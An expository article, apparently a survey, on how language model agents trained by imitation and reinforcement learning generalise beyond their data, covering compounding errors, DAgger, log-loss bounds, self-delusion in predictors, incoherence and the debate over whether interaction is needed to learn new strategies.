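# Whether language model agents can generalise strategies beyond their training data, and what limits composition in sequence prediction

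## What it means to go beyond the training data

In machine learning, a model generalises when it gives good outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. Every useful model does this to some degree. A language model, which learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues, can answer a question that nobody has worded that way before. How well language model agents generalise is a harder question. These systems use a language model to choose actions, such as commands on a computer or moves in a game, and they learn mostly from records of what people and programs have done. Researchers disagree about how well agents can act when the records contain no example to follow, and about why agents often fail to combine things they do well separately. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "new", which can mean anything from a chess position missing from the records to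 a way of playing that appears nowhere in them.

### From predicting text to acting

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Next-token prediction is the training method that raises the probability of the token that actually came next in the record. For a recorded text that opens with $x$ and continues with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the log-loss

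$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns. A recorded token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss. One to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The probability of a whole continuation is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so for any distribution over texts, some next-token predictor matches it exactly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, treat this as showing what a predictor can express, but not whether training will find that predictor. They also distinguish two processes that are both called next-token prediction. During training, the model receives the recorded tokens up to each position, even where it would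 have predicted different ones (teacher forcing). In use, the model's own output becomes its input for the next step.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how to turn a predictor into an agent by carrying out whatever action the model predicts a capable agent would take. A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess if someone makes those moves on a board. For a language model, the harness usually carries out the actions. The harness is the program around the model that also supplies its inputs, tools and memory. The predictor then serves, without further training, as a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The theory of imitation explains why the model may play worse than the grandmaster.

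Imitation learning means learning a policy by predicting the recorded actions of a demonstrator. It is usually called behaviour cloning when the learner never interacts with its environment during training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, write its loss as $-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ for recorded situations $s_i$ and expert actions $a_i$. This is the log-loss above with situations in place of preceding text and actions in place of tokens. They stress that such data leave out the results of actions the expert never took. For example, an agent trained only on records of successful flight bookings has not seen the error message that follows an invalid date.

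Reinforcement learning (RL) fills that gap by changing a policy so that actions followed by reward in its own attempts become more likely. In the notation of Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, it maximises

$$\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

the average reward over responses $y$ that the model itself produces to each prompt $x$, where $R$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. No recorded answer appears in the formula. RL can thus favour a response that nobody ever wrote, provided the model produces it at least now and then. Most current systems go through both kinds of training in turn, and "base model" will mean the model as it stands before the RL under study. The responses often contain a chain of thought: intermediate steps that the model writes out and can read back before it answers.

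### Training distribution, support and strategy

The training distribution gives the probability of each situation and response in the data a model learned from. Its support is the set of cases with a probability above zero. A test case is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its probability under the training distribution is zero or negligible.

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) started with about 528 million chess positions, removed about 2.5 million in which a side had, for example, three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour, and trained a model on the rest by behaviour cloning. Such positions arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. Removing them gave them probability zero in training, so the experimenters could test the model on them knowing that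 they were outside the training distribution.

Unlike the data's distribution, a language model's distribution gives every finite text a nonzero probability, because the function that computes it (softmax) never returns exactly zero. Its formal support therefore includes the correct proof of any theorem that has one. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct answers have probabilities so small that no realistic amount of sampling will produce them. For an agent, the relevant support is the practical one, the set of outputs likely to appear within a feasible number of samples. Training can move an answer into practical support without changing the formal support, and much of the argument about what RL adds depends on which kind of support a writer means.

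A strategy is a reusable way of choosing a series of actions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a small example in arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 10. An unknown number becomes 3 after someone adds 3 and then 1. To find it, one can reason forward by building the equation $x + 4 = 3$ and solving it, or reason backward by starting from the result and undoing each step: 3 minus 1 is 2, and 2 minus 3 is −1, which wraps round to 10. Both methods give 10, and both are strategies because they would also work on thousands of other problems.

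### Five kinds of novelty

There is no standard list of the kinds of generalisation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) found six in the literature on language processing, including generalisation across languages and across subject domains. A different division is more useful for agents, and a toy example shows it best.

Suppose an agent has learned by behaviour cloning from recorded games in a small grid world. It sees the whole map and can turn, step forward, pick up, drop and open. The goal square lies behind locked doors, and a key opens any one door of its colour and then breaks. The recorded player always takes the nearest key, opens the nearest door of that colour and repeats this until the way to the goal is clear. In the recordings, red keys always lie on the floor, while blue keys are sometimes in a box, which the player opens. No recorded game has more than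 two locked doors in a row, and every door has its own key. This world is only slightly simpler than real test-beds. *BabyAI* (2018) builds on a grid world with coloured keys, doors, balls and boxes, where the agent is rewarded only if it succeeds within a time limit. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses a level in which the key to the second door lies behind the first, and *DEIR* (2023) uses one with keys in boxes and balls in front of the doors.

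A new instance is a layout that the same generator could have produced, such as a blue key in a corner where no recorded game had one. It lies within the support of the training distribution and is missing from the data only because the number of recordings is finite. An agent that fails on new instances has memorised games. An ordinary held-out test set, drawn at random from the same source as the training data, checks only for this kind of failure.

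If an agent has opened boxes and used red keys, but never in the same game, then a red key in a box is a new combination of known parts. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that were each learned in other combinations. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, construct similar cases in mathematics, for instance training on common factors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials, then testing on common factors of polynomials. This kind of novelty comes in degrees. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses chains of operations on strings of letters, such as moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPL becomes NCCY) and then moving the first letter to the end (CCYN). It grades the novelty of a test by whether the model has seen all, some or none of the operations in the chain.

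Length generalisation is success on sequences or chains of steps longer than any in training. Here the test level has five locked doors in a row, with the key to each in the room before it. Each step is familiar, but no recording repeats the steps as many times. Sun and colleagues test a slightly wider notion, which they call exploratory generalisation, in which the same method is applied to a more complex instance, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one.

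Swapping the "pick up" and "drop" commands while keeping the same map gives the toy agent a new environment or interface. The goal is the same and the level is still solvable, but the agent has to infer that a command has changed when it does nothing. This follows *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which defines environmental novelty as a change that keeps the task but breaks an assumption on which a successful run relied. Its example is a directory that an agent expects to write to but finds is read-only. Novelty therefore depends on the agent's strategy. If only "drop" stopped working, the toy agent would meet no novelty, because it never needs to drop anything.

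The last case requires a new strategy. The level has one red key and eight red doors. One door leads to the goal and the other seven, including the nearest, open onto empty cupboards. An agent that follows the recorded habit of opening the nearest door breaks its only key in the wrong lock. It can succeed by starting at the goal on the map and tracing the route back to the right door. The rules and commands have not changed. Mészáros and colleagues make a similar distinction in chess between obeying the rules on an unfamiliar board, which they call rule extrapolation, and finding a good move there, which they call strategy adaptation. An agent can manage the first and fail at the second, as when every step it takes in the toy level is legal but it walks to the wrong door.

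There is no sharp line between a new strategy and a new combination of known parts. Someone who regards "trace a route" and "start from the goal" as parts the agent already has will call the eight-door level a new combination. So two experimenters can run much the same test and report opposite conclusions, depending on how finely they divide strategies into parts.

### One attempt and many

Agents built on language models act partly at random, so a single attempt says little about what lies within practical support. The usual remedy is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for that one problem

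$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.01$, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is about 92%.

Success rates at one attempt and at many attempts can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, so it scores 50% whether it gets one attempt or 256. A second model with a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt would score about 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256. Real models show milder versions of this reversal. Wu and colleagues compared a base model with the same model after RL on a leg-counting task. The RL model led 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led 40% to 30% with 1,024.

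The formula applies to each problem separately, and using a test-wide average for $p$ gives wrong answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported that their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Success rates varied widely between problems, and three printed in the paper had rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If every problem had a rate of 28.8%, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. Even for a single problem, putting an estimate of $p$ from a limited number of samples into the formula gives a pass@k that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore draw $n \geq k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ includes a correct one.

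A high pass@k can also come from luck. In the eight-door level, an agent that picks a red door at random succeeds one time in eight, so its pass@32 is nearly 99% even though it never traces a route. Success over many attempts is evidence that the right action lies within practical support, but it is weak evidence of a strategy unless there are too many possible answers to guess.

### Known and unknown training data

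We can say that an agent went beyond its training data only if we know what the data contained. The developers of the leading deployed models do not publish what theirs contains. If such a model solved the eight-door level, it might have devised the backward strategy or learned it from one of the many textbooks that recommend working back from the goal. Chen and colleagues faced this problem early. Codex had learned from a large fraction of the public code on GitHub, which already hosted more than ten collections of solutions to problems from one programming contest site. They therefore wrote their 164 test problems by hand, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee the problems were new. Contamination of later tests is a larger problem of the same kind.

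With small models, the experimenter controls the training data and can test whether a model goes beyond it by deleting relevant examples, as in the chess experiment. Krishnamurthy and colleagues have only partial control, because they start from an open model with 1.5 billion parameters whose earlier training already included mathematics. They give it arithmetic in which a scrambled set of symbols replaces the digits. This is meant to keep its earlier training from helping much, so that the forward and backward solutions in their own training set are the main strategies it has. Sun and colleagues generate problems from templates, each tied to one method, arguing that training on a mixture hides where an improvement came from. Neither measure erases what the model learned before, and tidier tasks are less like the work that people give to deployed agents.

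There are four kinds of evidence. Theory and argument can show what must happen under stated assumptions, though not whether real systems meet them. Controlled experiments can prove that a case was absent from training, but only in small models. Experiments that apply RL to language models can isolate the effect of the RL by comparing the same model before and after, but the earlier training data remains mostly unknown. Observing frontier systems, the most capable models of the day, shows what agents can now do but gives the least certainty about why.

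## Theory: learning a policy from recorded behaviour

An agent trained by behaviour cloning learns from the situations an expert reached and the actions the expert took there. Theorists have described four ways it can fail once it acts for itself. The task may depend on an action the expert never took. Small errors may lead the agent into situations the expert never reached. The agent may treat its own guesses as information, or it may choose actions as if a weaker agent were going to take the later ones. Some of these failures are much easier to fix than others.

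### Actions the expert never took

Suppose the toy grid world of keys and doors also contains a lever, which the recorded player never pulls. The lever opens every door in one version of the world and breaks every key in another. Both versions produce the same recordings, so no method can determine from the recordings which version the agent is in.

The reason is visible in the probability of a set $D$ of $n$ recorded games in a world $M$:

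$$P(D \mid M) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s^i_1) \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_E(a^i_h \mid s^i_h)\, P_M(s^i_{h+1} \mid s^i_h, a^i_h).$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $H$ is the number of steps in a game, and $P_M$ gives the probability of each next situation. The world enters only through $P_M$, and only for actions that the expert took. If worlds $M_1$ and $M_2$ agree on all of those, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}.$$

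Seeing a million games doesn't change the odds of which world we are in. Training also produces the same agent in both worlds. If that agent pulls the lever with probability $q$, it does the right thing with probability $q$ in one world and $1-q$ in the other, so no value of $q$ gives it a better than even chance in both.

When two worlds would produce the same recordings, the learner can favour one only through prior assumptions, such as a preference for simple rules or a belief that levers in games usually open things. Much of what looks like a prior assumption in a language model was learned from other data. A model trained on game manuals has evidence about levers, so the argument then applies only to pairs of worlds that would produce the same manuals as well as the same recordings. Passive data may also teach an agent the general strategy of trying an unfamiliar lever to see what happens,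 so that it can collect the missing evidence itself.

An agent that only has to match the recorded player can leave the lever alone. The argument therefore applies when an agent has to do better than the expert, or when it reaches a situation the expert never faced. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that for one family of learners even matching the expert can be impossible. These learners estimate the value of each action (the total reward to expect after it) and choose by those estimates instead of copying. The proof uses two environments, each with three states and two steps. Two actions have the same estimated value, so the learner picks between them at random, although the expert only ever took one. The other action leads to a state that is missing from the data. In at least one of the two environments, the learner's expected reward is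 at least 0.25 lower than the expert's, however many recordings it learns from. The maximum reward per step is 1. Copying the recorded actions would match the expert, because nothing in these environments is random.

### How small errors add up

A single mistake can also take an imitator off the recorded path. Ross and Bagnell published the standard analysis of this problem in 2010. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates that analysis, then challenges its usual interpretation.

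Take a task of $H$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose that at each step the imitator disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, measured in the situations that the expert reaches. An ordinary held-out test set measures exactly this. Until the first disagreement, the imitator follows the expert's path, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step $h$ is at most $\varepsilon$. After that, the imitator may be in situations with no recorded example, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at all $H-h+1$ remaining steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

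$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-h+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is about 5 for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200 steps, so doubling the length quadruples the bound. In the usual example of driving, recordings of a good driver show a car in the middle of its lane and contain no examples of steering back from the verge.

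The DAgger algorithm, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, addresses the problem by training the learner on situations it reaches itself. The learner acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation, and the learner trains on those answers before acting again. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, including the ones on the verge.

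To see what this buys, write the learner's total loss as a sum over its steps, where each term is the cost of one action by the learner if the expert took over immediately afterwards. Let $\mu$ be the largest cost that any single wrong action can have under that arrangement. A wrong action happens with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, so

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \mu H \varepsilon.$$

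If the expert can always repair a mistake with one extra step, then $\mu = 1$ and the bound for 100 steps falls from about 5 to 0.1. The bound also grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. Expert correction helps with mistakes that can still be repaired, but some can't be, and $\mu$ can then be as large as the whole reward. In the toy level with one key and eight doors, for example, opening the wrong door breaks the only key, and no expert could win from there.

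### The reply from log-loss

Ross and Bagnell showed that the quadratic bound is tight, since an environment with three states can produce the worst case. Many people took this to mean that recorded data are inherently worse than interaction for long tasks, but Foster and colleagues argue that the quadratic growth comes from a particular way of training on the data. The older analysis counts wrong actions one step at a time, whereas language models minimise log-loss, which amounts to choosing the policy that makes the complete recordings most probable.

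Long recordings are strong evidence against a slightly wrong policy. The expert's true policy assigns a probability of 1 to a recording of 10 steps and to a recording of 500. A candidate policy that gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 0.99 assigns about 0.90 to the 10-step recording, but less than 0.01 to the 500-step recording.

Foster and colleagues measure how far the learner's distribution over whole trajectories is from the expert's with the squared Hellinger distance, which for discrete distributions is $D^2(P,Q) = \sum_x (\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)})^2$. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, log-loss training on $n$ recordings gives

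$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}, \qquad \text{and from this} \qquad \text{lost reward} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward that a game can pay. The number of steps appears nowhere.

The proof works by comparing whole trajectories. The reward lost is at most $R$ times the probability that the learner and expert disagree at least once. That probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, because they follow the same path until they disagree. An error rate measured on the expert's recordings therefore also applies to the learner's own attempts, without compounding from step to step.

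With a million candidate policies, $\delta = 0.05$, and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, as for a proof that is either right or wrong, the bound is about $140/n$. So 14,000 recordings are enough to bring the loss down to 1%, however many steps the task has. If every step can give a reward of up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows linearly with $H$. DAgger achieves the same linear growth when mistakes are easy to repair.

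The guarantee requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates (realisability) and that $\log|\Pi|$ not grow with the length of the task, which is reasonable when one network handles every step. If each step has a separate policy and carries a reward, the quadratic growth returns and DAgger keeps its advantage. The $1/n$ rate also requires an expert who does not randomise. With a randomising expert, the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and when every step carries a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length. Interaction with the expert does not remove this growth either. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policy class, no interactive method improves on log-loss cloning in general.

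Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking task (50 to 500 steps) and an Atari game (50 to 300 steps), and the imitator's loss relative to the expert did not grow with length. The loss did grow on a third task, closing brackets in the right order, as length increased from 10 to 40 steps. They attribute this to the policy becoming more complex, and the expert network's weights did grow with length. None of this concerns length generalisation, because the theorem assumes the learner trains on recordings as long as the tasks it will face.

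### When the student cannot copy the teacher

Realisability often fails in practice. A small language model trained on a much larger model's answers may be unable to reproduce the larger model's policy with any setting of its own weights. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue that this failure explains more of the benefit of interaction than compounding error does.

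The language-model experiments used an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems. In each, the teacher was a base model trained further with RL, and the student was a fresh copy of the base model trained to imitate it. The student could certainly represent the teacher, because the two had the same architecture. Students trained on the teacher's recorded answers matched its accuracy. On-policy distillation, in which the student produces its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives them, brought no gain in accuracy or speed. When the recorded answers came from a teacher the student presumably could not represent, such as a far larger model that solves over 95% of the grade-school problems, the student fell well short of its teacher. This suggests that representability matters, but the evidence is limited because the teachers also differed in other ways.

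Zhang, Gai and colleagues also prove that recorded data can be inadequate for a task with a single step, where errors cannot compound. If a teacher solves 99 problems in 100 by a shortcut the student cannot reproduce, and one by a slow method it can, only about one recording in a hundred is useful to the student. On-policy distillation instead grades the student's own outputs. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a student of limited capacity can then concentrate on behaviour that the teacher supports without covering the teacher's full range.

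Viano and colleagues take the idea further. Copying an expert exactly means reproducing even how it chooses between equally good moves, whereas knowing the value of each move can be far simpler. Their algorithm, OVI, asks the expert for its action in situations the learner reaches. It then searches a set of candidate value functions for one that makes the expert's choices look better than the learner's, and adjusts the learner to close the gap. They prove that this works if the set contains the expert's true value function, even if the learner could never represent the expert's policy. Under the same assumption, an offline learner, which cannot query the expert, may need a number of recordings proportional to the number of states, even when the task has two steps and there are only two candidate value functions.

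The experiments used four small control tasks, in which the expert's network had 64 neurons per layer and the learner's was shrunk from 64 to 2. Behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well at full size but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI held up much better. The paper leaves open whether OVI would work for language models.

Noise in the recordings gives interaction another advantage. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert whose action is replaced by a random one with probability $\eta$ at each step, and ask the learner to match the expert without the noise. In the worst case, the number of recordings an offline learner needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. With 5% noise, about one 100-step recording in 170 has no random actions, and fewer than one 500-step recording in 100 billion. The number of queries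 grows only as a power of the length if the learner can query the noisy expert along its own path. An imitator that removes its teacher's random mistakes goes beyond its training data, because it plays better than the games it learned from. Some game-playing imitators do beat their demonstrators from recordings alone.

Sriraman and colleagues note that on-policy distillation often outperforms behaviour cloning even when teacher and student share an architecture, a setting where Zhang, Gai and colleagues found no gain. Noisier teachers may explain why the results differ. In Sriraman and colleagues' tests on modular addition and school mathematics, online distillation did much better than behaviour cloning when the teacher was noisy and about as well when the teacher was clean.

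### Mistaking a guess for evidence

So far the expert and the learner have seen the same things. A different problem arises when the expert knows something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog.

A prize is behind the left door or the right door with equal probability. Someone tells the expert which door it is behind, and the expert opens that door. The recordings contain the expert's choice and the result, but not what the expert was told. Half are "left, prize" and half are "right, prize". A perfect predictor of these recordings gives "left" a probability of 0.5 and, after either choice, predicts a prize with certainty. Both predictions are correct for the expert.

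Now the predictor has to act. It samples an action and gets "left". Its next prediction treats that action like any other recorded choice:

$$P(\text{prize left} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{P(\text{left} \mid \text{prize left})\,P(\text{prize left})}{P(\text{left})} = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 1.$$

The calculation uses the probability that an informed expert would choose left. But no expert made this choice. The predictor in effect tossed a coin, and a coin toss carries no news about the prize. The right calculation treats the action as an intervention, written $do(\text{left})$, which leaves beliefs about its causes alone:

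$$P(\text{prize left} \mid do(\text{left})) = P(\text{prize left}) = 0.5.$$

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion, and Douglas and colleagues call it an auto-suggestive delusion. In a single round the mistake is harmless, since any guess wins half the time. It does harm later, because an agent already certain where the prize is has no reason to pay a small fee to look behind the door before opening it.

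A slot-machine example shows the effect over many rounds. The machine has five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knows the best arm and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. This result should divide by three the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other single arm. But the imitator also counts its own pull as an expert's recommendation, which multiplies the same odds by six, so the odds double after a failed pull. Ortega and colleagues reported three runs of 20 rounds each. In one, the imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and collected 5 rewards, although arm 1 was the best. Another run settled mainly on arm 2, and the third found the best arm. When they treated past pulls as interventions, all three runs ended up mostly on arm 1.

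Douglas and colleagues suggest how this might look in a language model. A user asks who wrote a research paper, and the model, with no good information, guesses "Maxwell". It then predicts the next words from text that includes this guess. In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

Ortega and colleagues stress that the fault persists even if the data contain every possible sequence, and however expressive the model is. This does not contradict the log-loss theorem, which assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy from what it sees, because here the expert's choice depends on something hidden. If the learner can observe the hidden fact, say through a window in the door, the delusion disappears. Otherwise, they propose a remedy that resembles DAgger. The learner acts, its action goes into the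 history, and an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the action the expert would have taken. In DAgger, this feedback becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but it remains necessary when information is hidden.

Douglas and colleagues show that a learner does not need the expert if it can see what its own actions lead to. When the predictor picks a door itself, its choice is independent of where the prize is, so about half of its games end without a prize. A model retrained on those games correctly learns that "left" leads to a prize half the time. This correction depends on the games recording real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text goes back into its training data with no outside check, retraining confirms the delusion.

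To test this remedy, Douglas and colleagues built a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings of its secret code stayed fixed and five changed from game to game. The recorded experts knew the whole code. A small transformer trained on their games learned the fixed part, but it also learned that a player who has flipped the last few switches has opened the lock. Fine-tuning it on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, cut the gap between its predictions of success and the true probabilities from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A player who flips each of the five unknown switches once passes through 6 of their 32 settings, or 19%, so both figures are about what a single pass would give. Retraining corrected the model's predictions without producing much of a search strategy. The expert recordings still helped, since a model trained only on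 random play opened 0.05% of the locks.

### Planning for a weaker player

The hidden fact can also be who is playing. One can turn a predictor trained on games labelled with their results into an agent by placing the label "win" at the start and playing the moves it predicts. Douglas and colleagues found that such an agent may avoid good plans because the typical player in its data would have carried them out badly. They call this predictor-policy incoherence.

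One example is a game of three rounds in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Choosing three diamonds earns a reward of 1. Starting with a heart earns a reward of 1 with probability one half, whatever the player chooses later. Any other sequence earns nothing. The training data come from players who choose at random.

Of the random players who start with a diamond, a quarter go on to win, against half of those who start with a heart. Among winners, then, only a third started with a diamond:

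$$P(\text{diamond} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13.$$

An agent that follows the prediction opens with a heart two times out of three. When it opens with a diamond, it always plays two more and wins, because every winning game in the data that opens with a diamond continues that way. But it chooses its first card as if it would not play the other two diamonds. It therefore averages 2/3, whereas always choosing diamonds would give 1.

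Formally, let $\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s) = P_\pi(a \mid s, \text{win})$ be the policy obtained by conditioning policy $\pi$ on a win. The incoherence of $\pi$ is

$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_s D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{G}(\pi)(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when asking for a win no longer changes the agent's moves.

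Repeated retraining removes the fault. Let the agent play, keep the games it won, train on those and repeat. In the card game, the chance of opening with a diamond goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, because the odds double every round. The general proof works backwards from the last move. For a single decision, $k$ rounds of retraining give

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,P(\text{win} \mid a)^k,$$

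so the actions most likely to win crowd out the rest. Once the last move is nearly optimal, the value of the move before it settles at what good play can achieve, and the same argument applies there, and so on back to the first move.

The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, a fixed number of steps, a single win-or-lose result at the end, and training that reproduces the winning games exactly. It also assumes that the starting policy gives every action some probability, which may not be enough in practice. For example, a first move might always win but have a starting probability of one in a million, while the alternative wins half the time. With exact training, the two moves become equally likely after 20 rounds. But with 10,000 games per round, the better move has only about a 1% chance of appearing in the first round, and training on a finite set of games gives no reason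 to favour a move that never appeared in them. The theorem requires only that each action have a nonzero probability, but in practice an agent needs a useful action to be likely enough to appear in its training games.

To test retraining, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, conditioned it on winning, and had it play a random opponent. They then fine-tuned it twice on 10,000 of its own games. Counting a draw as half a win, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it moved first in all the fine-tuning games. Their empirical measure of incoherence for the first player fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees coherence only in the limit. But the experiment doesn't show that reduced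 incoherence caused the improvement in play.

### Which limits are absolute

Only the two-environments argument holds for any loss function, model size or quantity of recordings, because no learner can distinguish two environments from recordings on which they agree. But very little new information can be enough to distinguish them. In the environments that Viano and colleagues use to prove their lower bound for offline learners, OVI succeeds after a single query to the expert about a state that the expert does not normally visit.

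The learner still has to reach the informative state. Foster and colleagues describe an environment in which one state reveals which of two experts the learner should copy. Neither expert visits that state, so it never appears in the recordings. DAgger does not exploit it either, because it collects corrections only along its ordinary path. An algorithm that deliberately visits the state identifies the expert within a few games.

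The other limits depend on how people train the agent. Log-loss removes the quadratic growth of errors if the student can represent the expert and the recordings are clean. If either condition fails, interaction can compensate for much of the resulting error. No amount of the same data removes delusion or incoherence. Recordings that include what the expert knew would prevent delusion, and games by players who carry out their plans well would prevent incoherence. Feedback on the agent's own actions also removes both, but only for actions that the agent is likely enough to try.

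## Arguments over whether learning something new requires interaction

Feedback on an agent's own actions can correct faults that no number of recordings would fix, but this doesn't show that an agent needs such feedback to learn anything new. People who argue about this often confuse whether the agent has to act and see what happens with whether its weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) have to change. An agent with fixed weights can still act, keep a record of its attempts in its context (the text it can currently read), and adjust its behaviour based on that record.

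### Human data as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human data limit what an agent can discover. Human data do not contain undiscovered theorems or technologies, they say, and the data that could still improve a strong agent are running out. They add that an agent trained to match human reasoning or please human judges cannot find out where those people are wrong. They conclude that further progress needs data from the agent's own interaction with its environment, and that these data improve as the agent does.

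Their main example is that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments, and an agent that cannot run experiments will become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. Human judges impose a similar limit if they rate an action before seeing its results. For example, someone who has eaten a cake gives better feedback on it than an expert who has only read the recipe.

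Undiscovered theorems are missing from any library almost by definition, but this is weak evidence that learning them requires interaction, because the library can still contain everything needed to prove them. The history of physics shows that people needed new observations, but not that a learner has to make them itself. A model trained on old texts could also read the records of later experiments. Someone has to make a new observation only when the existing records leave a question open, such as what a lever does when no recorded player has ever pulled it.

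Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from two systems trained by RL. AlphaZero discovered strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, started from about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But neither chess nor formal mathematics contains hidden facts. The rules determine which moves win and which proofs are valid, so a fast enough computer could work these out without playing a game. Practice gave the systems a reliable check on every attempt and weights that made good attempts more likely. These results show that experience can be enough to find new strategies, but not that it is necessary.

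Silver and Sutton write in one place that imitation "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics, and in another they make the stronger claim that agents trained by human-centred RL cannot go beyond existing human knowledge at all. The stronger claim is hard to defend, because an imitator that removes its teacher's random mistakes already plays better than the teacher. Silver and Sutton also define RL broadly, as learning by trial and error through any means, including adaptation within the context, so an agent with frozen weights could count as learning from experience.

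### Predicting can be harder than writing

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) rejects one version of the ceiling argument, that a model trained to predict human text can become no more capable than the people who wrote it. One of its examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Anyone can write "8633, 89, 97" by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. If each number is one token, a model that guesses evenly among the 25 primes below 100 has a log-loss of about 3.2 on "89", while a model that can factor has a loss near zero. To lower its loss, the model therefore has to learn factoring, a skill the writer never used.

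Predicting ordinary text can be harder than writing it. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model predicting that section has to anticipate the outcome. An author may spend hours on a paragraph that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each token. Predicting which mistake someone will make can also take more skill than making it.

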